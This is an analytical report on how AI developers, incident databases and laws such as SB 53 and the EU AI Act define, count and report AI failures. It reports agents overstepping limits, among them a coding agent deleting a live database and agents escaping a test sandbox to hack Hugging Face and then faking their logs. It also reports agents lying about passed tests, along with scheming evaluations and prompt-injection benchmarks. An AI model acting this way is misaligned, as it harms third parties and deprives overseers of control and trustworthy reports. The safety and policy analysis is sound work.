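Suppose a coding agent can't run a program's tests but tells the user that they all passed. OpenAI would count this as "coding deception". Anthropic measures dishonest code summaries, according to Digital Applied (2026), which quotes the rate from page 155 of the Fable 5 card. Google DeepMind's approach is less direct. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* has a capability level for "stealth and situational awareness". In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues test for abilities a model would probably need for scheming, which they define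 as "knowingly and covertly pursuing an objective misaligned with its developer's intentions".

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026, read with the framework |
| Name | Coding deception | Dishonest code summaries | Stealth and situational awareness |
| What counts | Misleading claims in the final response, such as a false report of a completed check | A dishonest summary | Having the abilities needed for scheming |
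| Test | Coding tasks chosen to tempt the model into dishonesty | Code summaries | Reasoning problems |
| Result or unit | Rate for GPT-5.6 Sol is four times as high | 4.6%, against 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Whether the model reaches a set level |
| Changes after release | Corrections, clearer explanations, new test versions | Mainly corrections | Possible updates, for example new evaluations |

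A buyer can't use these results to rank the three models. OpenAI and Anthropic use different tasks, and each compares a new model with one of its own older ones. Google's test measures the ability to act stealthily, so it might not detect the agent in the example, which could lie clumsily without that ability. A model could also have the ability and never use it. Google's approach makes more sense for ruling out serious scheming, since a model that lacks the necessary abilities shouldn't be able to scheme successfully even if it is inclined to.

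A separate post, *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, describes tests of how Gemini models tend to behave. A reader points out in a comment that sabotage became less common when the testers removed phrases such as "a powerful agentic AI" from the scenario. Two developers could therefore use the same definition and still get different rates because they worded the scenario differently.

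The summaries at the front of Anthropic's cards are easier to read but less precise. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 posed "very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models". Anyone who copied only "very low" into a comparison would miss the increase. In July Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 partly by comparing it with Fable 5, so readers need the June card to understand the July one.

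### One model, many rates

Even a single card can contain very different figures for one broad failure. OpenAI ran several tests of whether its models respect limits on what they may do:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to get past a refusal by an automatic reviewer | 0% | 5% |
| Tries to get past a barrier such as an "access denied" error | 19% | 64% |
| Attacks an off-limits system during a very hard hacking exercise | 0% | 55.4% |
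| Causes an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 3.4% | 18.8% |
| Gets a flag for serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work | 0.063% | 0.135% |

Astra did better than Sol in every test, which is good evidence of an improvement in these settings. But the rate at which Astra exceeds its instructions could be given as 0% or 19%, depending on the test. The 19% comes mostly from low-stakes situations, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards that might have stopped the model. The figure for coding work comes from 54,218 tasks based on real requests from OpenAI's staff, so it is closer to ordinary use inside the company.

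The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own hacking exercise and got a different result. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%), but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. An entry for "attacks systems outside the task" could therefore list 0% from OpenAI's exercise or 12% from the institute's. Astra also often considered whether the institute's environment was simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's behaviour.

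OpenAI also changes its names and categories. It now uses "oversight gaming" for what its previous card called "undermining evaluation validity", and it tracks 11 categories of misbehaviour, up from six. It warns that scores for challenging prompts in earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones. A permanent number for each failure mode would at least let readers follow name changes.

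Real incidents affect later cards. Earlier OpenAI models had misbehaved in an incident involving Hugging Face, in which difficult hacking exercises were central. OpenAI then designed the test with the off-limits system and reported the results in Astra's card. On 9 September it added an explanation of how the test related to the incident and to Astra's training. Anthropic's changes soon after release have been more routine. Two days after publishing the Fable 5 card, it corrected model names on figures and an error in the settings for one test, among other things. It described the visa forms and the false police tip in its separate October report. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) mentions possible updates "as the model is improved or revised", but a model can cause an incident without being revised.

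### No flaw without a stated purpose

To judge whether a failure rate is acceptable, readers also need to know what the developer meant the model to do. McGregor, Anoke and Judd (2024) made this argument in *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards* when a flaw-finding exercise opened at the DEF CON hacker conference. They defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's "defined intent and scope", so a model whose card states neither can't have a flaw in this sense. An invented court case, for example, is a serious problem in a legal assistant but may be what a novelist wants.

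They also explained why developers can't simply report every bad answer as a security vulnerability. Even a model that refuses 99% of prompts for toxic text will produce billions of toxic answers if enough people use it. Its developer would have to file billions of reports, many of them about failures with the same cause.

For the exercise, the organisers wrote a new card covering OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and its filter, WildGuard. They deliberately claimed that OLMo supported all common uses, which gave the hackers a broad claim to disprove. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants submitted 200 flaw reports in two days and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money.

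The judges returned most reports at the first check. Participants had typically found one prompt that produced a harmful answer, which didn't show that OLMo failed more often than its card implied. The judges began paying $50 for interesting single prompts and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Many people then submitted single prompts that tricked the filter, so the judges stopped paying for those after the first day. One security engineer was frustrated when the judges first rejected his single prompts, and again when they stopped paying for those that tricked the filter. The $50 payments kept him going in between. He learned to collect better evidence and earned $2,350.

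The judges also discovered a problem with the set-up through the reports. When WildGuard flagged a prompt, the software asked OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, instead of blocking the answer. This made the combination easier to trick than the organisers had expected. A customer could not have learned this from separate scores for the model and its filter, so McGregor and colleagues want developers to report the performance of the whole system.

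Another participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it false. The organisers changed the card to exclude that use. McGregor and colleagues think the change makes responsible users much less likely to repeat two incidents in which lawyers submitted invented cases to courts. That seems optimistic, because OLMo could still give the advice and lawyers who don't check citations may not read model cards.

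The change also exposes a weakness in defining flaws by intent. A developer can remove a flaw by promising less, so a model whose card promises little may appear to have fewer flaws than an identical model whose card promises more. A failure-mode sheet for invented legal citations would apply to both models. The card should still state the intended use, so buyers can decide whether the failure matters.

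### EvalCards

In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) propose a short summary of test results that developers would publish wherever people get the model. The summary lists the languages and kinds of input and output that the developer tested. For each test of ability or safety, it gives the benchmark, the metric, the score without worked examples in the prompt, and any score from another way of prompting, and developers can add footnotes to the summary.

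The researchers filled in a card for a version of OLMo 2, whose developer publishes more than most. They still had to search other papers and benchmark websites to find which metrics the developer had used. Only three of the nine ability tests had a score in the column intended for comparison, because the developer had put worked examples in the prompts for the other six. The safety section had a single score, 80.6. This was an average over six sets of tests, so it could hide a poor result on one of them.

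EvalCards would make such gaps easy to see, but they don't require any particular benchmark, so two developers could complete every field without sharing a single test. Unlike Red Hat's proposed Hazard-Aware System Card, EvalCards also don't assign a number to each failure. Dhar and colleagues have not yet tested EvalCards with users.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a later proposal with a similar name, warns that developers might present a complete record as proof of good testing, even though the tests it describes could be weak.

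### Why developers use different formats

Developers have some good reasons for not using one format. The best is that tests become less informative as models improve. OpenAI dropped two older tests of resistance to malicious instructions because recent models had nearly perfect scores. If every company had to keep reporting those tests, readers could compare the cards easily but would learn little about new models.

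The companies also make release decisions under different safety policies. Anthropic checks whether a model has crossed one of its thresholds, and Google checks whether a model has reached one of its capability levels, so each reports the evidence that its own policy calls for. Google also keeps its model cards short and puts more of the argument in documents such as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*. That is reasonable for readers who want only the basics, as long as the rest is easy to find.

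Dhar and colleagues expect developers to object to the extra work and to the embarrassment of publishing uneven results. The extra work is a fair concern for a small team, but less so for a company that already publishes hundreds of pages. Embarrassment is a poor reason to leave out a failure, though it probably explains some omissions.

Outsiders can't make the cards comparable by converting everyone's scores to one scale. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) converted scores for ten models on seven indicators, but had to estimate 13 of the 70 values, and it cautions that the conversion doesn't make the underlying tests equivalent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) left model cards out of its comparison of 12 companies, partly because the level of detail varied even among one company's cards.

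The developers' reasons don't prevent them from adding a few shared tests to their own. OpenAI already runs new tests on its previous model, and Anthropic and OpenAI have tested each other's models, so running the same test on several models is practical. When a shared test is no longer useful, the companies could replace it and run both the old and new versions for one release.

For each result, a developer could give the failure-mode number, the test version, the number of failures and runs, and which safeguards were on. OpenAI's report of 34 serious flags in 54,218 coding tasks is already close to this format. Another developer could report its count the same way, but the two rates would be comparable only if both developers used the same tasks and the same definition of "serious".

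## What can be counted in a shared incident database

OpenAI could give a rate for serious misbehaviour in coding work because it knew how many tasks it had run. The editors of an incident database can count failures but can't calculate a rate, since nobody tells them how often people used the same systems without trouble.

The count of failures depends on who compiles it. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, looked for incidents affecting workers in two public collections and found 600 in the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor but 57 in the AI Incident Database. The searches differed because the OECD monitor has a "workers" label, while Ledford had to search the AI Incident Database by keyword and kept only cases in which AI had already affected people's work. About 35% of the OECD entries concerned future threats, but excluding them would still leave about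 390.

### What counts as one incident

*What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) cites an estimate that, after an update in late December 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour. An editor could record one incident for the update, one for each person in the images, or one for each image. Counting each image would add more incidents from a single hour than the rest of the AI Incident Database contains.

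Readers also confuse incidents with reports. In March 2026 the AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, according to a count that Krawczyk and colleagues cite, so a headline that counted reports as incidents would overstate the total by a factor of about four.

Entries can also represent very different amounts of harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes a search of the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The search found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold increase. The researchers' software estimated that the number of harmful conversations these entries represented rose at least five-thousandfold, from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Two broad entries account for nearly all of the increase in conversations. One was about an OpenAI statement on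 how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other was about chatbot characters on several platforms.

### News grouped by software and news grouped by hand

The OECD's monitor runs almost entirely on software. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. One language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly cause it. The software then classifies the individual articles and gives the event the most common label, so an incident can become a hazard if two of three articles are about what might happen next.

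Before the monitor adds an event, another model compares it with the ten most similar events already there to determine whether to merge them. Articles published more than four days after the event are likely to become a separate entry. For example, the monitor could count a death linked to a chatbot three times if it makes the news when it happens, when the family sues and when the company settles.

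The AI Incident Database's editors can file a late article under the original incident, but they depend on what people send them. *A pragmatic classification framework* reports that 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions, and that most of those who described their methods passed on articles they happened to read.

The search for self-harm cases shows the difference between the two methods. For 2025, the OECD monitor returned 77 matches and the AI Incident Database returned 12. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories about chatbots, the OECD matches yielded three individual cases, while the 12 from the AI Incident Database included six, though the filters were not quite the same.

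Hand-curated collections miss a great deal too. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) compared incidents with "agent" in the title in the AI Incident Database and in AIAAIC, another curated collection. The first had 16 and the second 20, but only six appeared in both. It is tempting to estimate the total from this overlap, as ecologists do when they mark the fish from one catch and count the marked ones in the next:

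estimated total = first catch × second catch / number caught twice = 16 × 20 / 6 ≈ 53

The formula assumes that the two editors find incidents independently. Editors who read the same newspapers will record the same famous incidents and miss the same obscure ones, which makes the estimate of 53 too low. If the editors have different rules about what to include, the overlap shrinks and the estimate comes out too high, and nobody knows which error is larger.

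### Why a rising count may not mean rising danger

The number of incidents in a database depends on three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms that reach the database

Booth reports that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by about 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 surpassed the 2024 total. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, attributes part of the rise to closer press attention. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, describes an opposite effect, in which journalists lose interest as AI failures become routine. The paper suggests that this second effect is probably much stronger, in which case incidents have increased more than the database shows.

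Some harms hardly ever reach a database. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that a child's growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces an event that anyone could report.

Using shares instead of totals does not remove the problem. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts coverage into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share. If stories about child safety rose from 100 to 150 while all stories rose from 1,000 to 3,000, child safety's share would fall from 10% to 5%.

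To separate use from danger, researchers need a figure for use. For the self-harm question, *A pragmatic classification framework* estimates one from surveys, web traffic and OpenAI's own statistics:

| US chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 4 million | 12 million |
| Chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million |
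| Share | 60% | 33% |

On these figures, harmful conversations rose by two thirds while the risk in each conversation nearly halved. The shares are probably too high, because OpenAI measured bad answers in deliberately challenging conversations and the researchers applied its figures to every other chatbot. Their simulation gave a 59% probability that use was rising while risk was falling. The incident databases contributed very little to this estimate, since a dozen entries are too few to reveal much about millions of conversations.

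Database counts can be checked better for driverless cars, because California makes companies that test them report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the state's collision records with the AI Incident Database, month by month. The correlation was only 0.12, and allowing for late news reports barely improved it. The paper also used each set of records to assign every month to a phase, such as "rapid expansion". The two sets of phases agreed little more often than by chance (κ = 0.06).

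The comparison is somewhat unfair to the database, because its incidents also included Teslas under human supervision and a few crashes outside California. Still, a reader of the news record could hardly have told which months had many collisions.

Abraham and colleagues divided the database's incidents by the miles driven. The monthly count was flat, but incidents per million miles appeared to fall. They conclude that more driving, rather than more dangerous cars, explains the number of incidents. That may be right, but the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

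### The Agent Incident Registry

An incident database can be useful without a figure for how much the systems are used, if its editors are strict about what each record means. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) presents 487 records of events involving AI agents that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026. It excludes deepfakes, disputes over training data and tests for biased output, among other things.

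A search of 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, lists of software flaws, researchers' disclosures, court records and the press, found 602 candidate records. Possible duplicates were linked by shared identifiers, sources and dates, and by similar titles. A curator reviewed every link, and merging 115 duplicates left 487 records.

Each record needs a page that the team could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation that establishes the event. The team set aside 52 leads that had no such page. It rates 457 records as high-confidence and 30 as medium-confidence; those 30 rest on secondary reports. A quotation proves that the source made a claim, but the claim may still be wrong.

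Every record has a permanent number, such as AIR-2025-0061. If the editors merge two records, they redirect the old number to the new one and never reuse it. One team issues all the numbers, which avoids the overlaps that Red Hat's proposal would allow. But the numbers refer to events or particular vulnerabilities, so they do not replace an identifier for a failure mode.

A record can cover a single event, a campaign of attacks or a software flaw. A research demonstration that led to more than 30,000 downloads counts as one record, and so does another that ran code on the machines of 16 people who had not agreed to it.

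The most useful feature is a set of separate labels for who acted, how the event was discovered and whether anyone was actually harmed.

| Label | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Who acted** | | |
| The agent | 380 | 124 |
| Someone else, with the AI system as the target | 69 | 29 |
| A person relying on the AI's output | 36 | 31 |
| Nobody; a tester only drew out a response | 2 | 0 |
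| **How it came to light** | | |
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Researcher or company disclosed a weakness | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The harm label matters because it separates cases that many lists would count simply as incidents. In July 2025, a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after repeated instructions not to change anything, which counts as realised harm. The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot does not, because nobody documented any harm to a customer.

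The visa forms became public a month too late to be included in this version of the registry. A curator would probably label them as a failure in which the agent acted and there was no attacker. The harm label would be harder to choose, because the State Department processed none of the forms.

We don't know how consistently different people would apply these labels. One curator assigned or settled the first set, and a second person checked all 487 records while looking at the existing labels, so Kumar and colleagues rightly report no figure for inter-rater agreement. They marked 113 records in which it was debatable who had acted. Depending on how those cases are settled, the share of agent-acted records with realised harm could range from 27% to 42%.

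Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for AI agents, so it could benefit if agents look dangerous.

### What 24% describes

Kumar and colleagues base their main analysis on the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realised harm. This share changes a good deal depending on which records are included.

| Records included | With realised harm | Share |
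|---|---|---|
| Main records | 81 of 336 | 24% |
| Main records with high confidence | 70 of 314 | 22% |
| Main records without the largest source | 81 of 261 | 31% |
| Main records without the ten largest sources | 67 of 166 | 40% |
| Main records plus systems that are not generative | 124 of 380 | 33% |
| All records | 184 of 487 | 38% |

The largest source, the website of an independent security researcher or team, supplied 75 of the 336 main records, none of them with realised harm. Without that website, the share of records with realised harm would have been 31%, although agents would have done the same amount of damage.

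Realised harm appears in 8% of records about assistants, 8% of those about agents that need a person's approval, 24% of those about partly autonomous agents and 54% of those about fully autonomous ones. More independent agents therefore seem more dangerous, and a manager could easily mistake these figures for proof that human approval works.

But researchers' disclosures and demonstrations, which rarely involve harm, made up 76 of the 83 records about assistants and only 26 of the 59 about fully autonomous agents. When Kumar and colleagues reweighted all the records to give each group the same mix of sources, the four shares became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, and most of the pattern disappeared. The reweighted figures are also unreliable, because the approval group had so few attacks and failures from real use. Human approval may well prevent harm, but the registry's data cannot establish whether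 it does.

### The comparison with InjecAgent

Kumar and colleagues also used the registry to look for gaps in a benchmark, *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024). It tests agents against indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in something the agent reads. In one case, a user asks whether a dentist has good reviews, and one of the reviews contains an instruction to book an appointment. The benchmark combines 17 user requests with 62 attacks to make 1,054 cases.

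In InjecAgent, Zhan and colleagues found that an agent built on GPT-4 carried out the attacker's instructions in 24% of valid runs. The registry's figure happens to be 24% too, but only InjecAgent's is a failure rate, because the researchers knew how many runs they had done.

The registry sorts records by 12 "attack surfaces", the kinds of system involved in the event. Kumar and colleagues matched InjecAgent's cases to three of these, based on which products the simulated tools resembled: 434 to workplace assistants, 434 to browser agents and 186 to coding agents. All the cases run in one generic test program, so a literal match would have covered only one surface.

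All 1,054 cases involve an attacker, while the registry has 92 failures without one. In some of these failures, agents ran destructive commands or published something without being asked to.

The figure of 92 overstates the gap for a benchmark of language-model agents. Kumar and colleagues' more detailed counts imply that 44 of those failures involved physical machines without generative AI, and that the agent did not act in another ten. The remaining 38 are still enough to show that a company relying on InjecAgent alone would never test for a kind of failure that has already happened many times.

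Zhan and colleagues designed InjecAgent for one type of attack, so this is not a criticism of it. Some other agent tests do cover failures without attackers. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) describes a group of benchmarks in which the user's request is harmless and there need not be an attacker. In one example, an agent has to change a login setting for one user and changes it for everybody.

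*LPS-Bench* (2026) includes both attacks and innocent requests with missing details. When agents completed the innocent requests, they did so safely only 7% of the time, a lower rate than for any kind of attack in the benchmark. They tended to fill in the missing details themselves instead of asking. The agent behind the visa forms may have done something similar when its practice page was missing.

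The comparison also does not show how testers should divide their time. Covering three of 12 surfaces does not mean covering a quarter of the risk, because a surface may have many records only because it attracted many researchers. Kumar and colleagues suggest using the records as a source of new tests, for example by varying an agent's permissions or the state of its system without adding an attacker. A tester could give an agent a copy of a live database, instruct it not to change the copy, and set a task that is hard to finish without changing it.

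### The precedent in aviation

Aviation has learned for decades from incident reports that cannot be used to calculate a rate. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report incidents voluntarily. Someone who reports within ten days gets limited immunity from penalties, and NASA removes identifying details.

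NASA's *ASRS Database Online* says that expert analysts code the reports but NASA does not verify them. Memory is one source of error. According to the FAA, even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence, and their estimates can differ considerably from the flight recorder's data. Some people never report an incident because they have not heard of the system or do not think the incident was serious enough.

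The FAA therefore advises against using the reports to work out distributions or trends, but says they may be "very effective for identifying hazards". Suppose 10 pilots report a confusing sign at one airport and 40 report a similar sign at another. The second sign may be worse, or the second airport may be busier or have pilots who report more. Either way, both signs should be inspected.

AI incident databases have less information to draw on than aviation databases, because most of their records come from journalists or outside researchers, while an aviation report comes from someone who was involved or saw what happened. In the Agent Incident Registry, the sources for 390 of the 487 records do not establish whether a safeguard worked, so those records are little help in deciding which safeguards to copy.

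### Questions for a database

The answers below assume that editors have removed duplicates and kept links to the evidence.

| Question | Can incident records answer it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Has this kind of failure happened before? | Yes, if there is a well-supported record; finding none proves little | A search of other databases |
| Do our tests leave out a known failure? | Yes, but they cannot show that the tests are complete | Open-ended testing |
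| How many people did it harm? | At best, a minimum | Surveys, company records |
| Is one company's agent safer than another's? | No | The same tests on both |
| Is AI becoming more dangerous to use? | No | Figures for use, and a steady rate of reporting |
| Does human approval prevent harm? | No | Similar tasks with and without approval |

Answering the first two questions is enough for many practical decisions. A developer about to connect an agent to a live database can read about the deletion in AIR-2025-0061 and keep a backup that the agent cannot reach, without knowing how often such deletions happen.

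## Which failures organisations must report and which they disclose

Other developers can learn from the Replit database deletion because it became public. When a company catches a failure in its own tests, it may be the only one that knows. Even a good failure-mode sheet can then help others only if the law requires the company to report the failure or the company chooses to disclose it.

### Four definitions and their deadlines

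The EU AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents". The definition quoted by Sidhu and colleagues covers incidents in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The deadlines of two, ten and 15 days described earlier are for high-risk systems. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had separate reporting duties since August 2025, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026.

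California's SB 53 is much narrower. It covers developers of frontier models, meaning the largest ones, and took effect in January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Developers have to report a "critical safety incident", which is any of the following:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them without permission, and somebody dies or suffers an injury as a result.
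2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and somebody dies or suffers an injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This has to happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and it has to show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Under the law, as published on Counsel Stack, developers have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

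New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition with a 72-hour deadline, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Developers with revenue above $500 million must also register with the state. Chip Dispatch puts the fines at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that in November the state announced a team to enforce the law. Illinois has a law with the same definition that also takes effect in 2027.

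The widest of the four definitions is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), non-binding guidance from the US standards institute (NIST), an intelligence agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency (CISA). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for highly capable AI. Its term for a reportable failure is "control incident". An agent causes one if it does something significant that nobody instructed it to do, and thereby oversteps the limits its operator set on the task or weakens the measures that keep humans in charge. The limits can be implicit, and the incident counts even if it harms nobody outside the developer. If an attacker's hidden instructions caused the action, as with the EchoLeak flaw in Copilot, the guidance treats the action as instructed, so it is not a control incident.

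The guidance also covers near misses, which it defines as events that could have become control incidents, whether or not they could have caused harm. An agent's blocked attempt to reach a live government site could therefore count.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Federal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Control incident, control near miss |
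| Must harm have occurred? | Yes | Yes, except for deception | Yes, except for deception | No |
| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days for high-risk systems | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | None that binds |
| Status in December 2026 | Rules for general-purpose models in force | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | Voluntary |
| Covers the visa forms? | Probably not | No | No | Probably |

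### The visa forms under each definition

The visa forms didn't hurt anyone or disrupt infrastructure. A lawyer might look for a breach of fundamental rights if the model had entered a real person's details, but no published account mentions that.

SB 53 excludes the case more clearly. Published accounts do not suggest that the model deceived Anthropic, and 20 incomplete applications fall far short of a catastrophe. Cross also describes the model as "non-frontier", and the law encourages but does not require reports about smaller models. The RAISE Act would also exclude the event if it happened again in 2027.

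Under the federal guidance, the model's action was uninstructed, because its task was to fill in a practice copy, and it went beyond a limit that was at least implicit. Whether the action was "significant" is less clear. The guidance has developers set their own criteria for severity and leaves a common scoring system for future work, so one developer could dismiss a single incomplete form as trivial while another reported it.

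The false police tip is harder to classify. That model had to invent its own tasks, so sending a tip could count as following its instructions, although nobody at Anthropic wanted it to send one.

Anthropic reported the visa forms, although no law in force at the time seems to have required it to. The White House's task force then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer reports that the task force put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process for this. The task force is also interested in hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules), which the guidance on control incidents largely leaves out. Developers have therefore been told to report incidents immediately, but the definition they have covers only some of those incidents.

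The deadlines also depend on when they start to run. Anthropic discovered the forms in late September and told the State Department on 8 October. That would be about on time under a 15-day rule and late under a 72-hour one. Neither rule would penalise the four months before Anthropic noticed the first application. Counting from discovery is fair, since nobody can report a failure they don't know about, but it gives developers little reason to look for failures. A separate duty to review the records of agents with internet access within, say, a week would fix that.

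### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The best test of these laws so far came in July 2026. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how OpenAI was evaluating the hacking abilities of agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the evaluation and confined the agents to an environment without internet access. The agents got out through a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers.

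According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to the test. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and OpenAI said on 21 July that the agents were its own. Mission Local reports that the agents left one another messages on a hidden board. About 1,200 agents found the board, and 700 joined the attack.

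At a hearing on 10 August, a state official said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena had examined that question in July. Three of the law's four categories of reportable incident require an injury or a catastrophe, which leaves deception. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but the public record didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The exception for tests probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to see whether agents would attack a real company. The hardest requirement to meet was a materially higher catastrophic risk, since the incident injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

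In late August, after the hearing, investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This makes the case for deception considerably stronger, but it doesn't settle whether the incident showed a higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena object more generally that SB 53 requires a developer to report only if the model deceived it, which the developer often can't tell until somebody has investigated.

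The state's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is sensible, but this breach was far from routine. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a policy institute, explains that the law is meant to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy. The threshold is too high for that purpose, because it excluded one of the most informative incidents of the year.

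OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by the research institute GovAI. The notification alone does not show that the breach was a "serious incident" under EU law, since a company may report an event as a precaution. GovAI also points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

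According to Mission Local, the voluntary investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or its response had worked. Outsiders learned much more about what the agents did than about what the company's staff knew.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, later asked California to strengthen it. A stronger law would also apply to OpenAI's competitors. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, believes his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident.

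### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, companies that agents had broken into, and government evaluators. It makes seven recommendations:

1. Make near misses reportable.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
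4. Require more reliable ways to identify whose agent was responsible.
5. Specify which data developers have to keep.
6. Try out safe harbours, which give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first would have made the most difference in California. SB 53 already covers internal use in principle, since a report must state whether the incident involved internal use. OpenAI's incident fell outside the law mainly because it did not cause enough harm.

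Better identification of agents would help the people affected by them. For five days the public knew that an autonomous agent had attacked Hugging Face but not whose agent it was. A State Department clerk who saw an odd visa application would have had even less information.

The third recommendation is the most expensive, and few people are qualified to do the work. It would make sense to begin with a handful of investigations a year and let the regulator decide what they cover, so that the company under investigation cannot exclude its own conduct.

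### Sharing within the industry

Developers also exchange information they do not publish. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to share information about serious risks. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

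They share three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks
- threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with weapons, hacking and acting autonomously

Members may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as designing tests or improving safeguards. These limits help protect trade secrets and keep the exchange within competition law. They also make it easier for a company to tell a rival about a weakness, since the rival may not use the information to build a better product.

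The Forum reports that the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies, but its account doesn't describe any of these improvements. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found it unclear how the agreement works in detail. Hugging Face was not one of the six participants, so a warning shared only among them would not have reached it.

The case of an agent sending visa forms to the wrong website fits the three categories poorly. Nobody attacked the model, and filling in a form is not a dangerous capability. Members of the Frontier Model Forum could call the behaviour a weakness that affects "intended functionality", but they probably did not have this kind of error in mind. The Forum also told a NIST workshop in May 2026 that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting.

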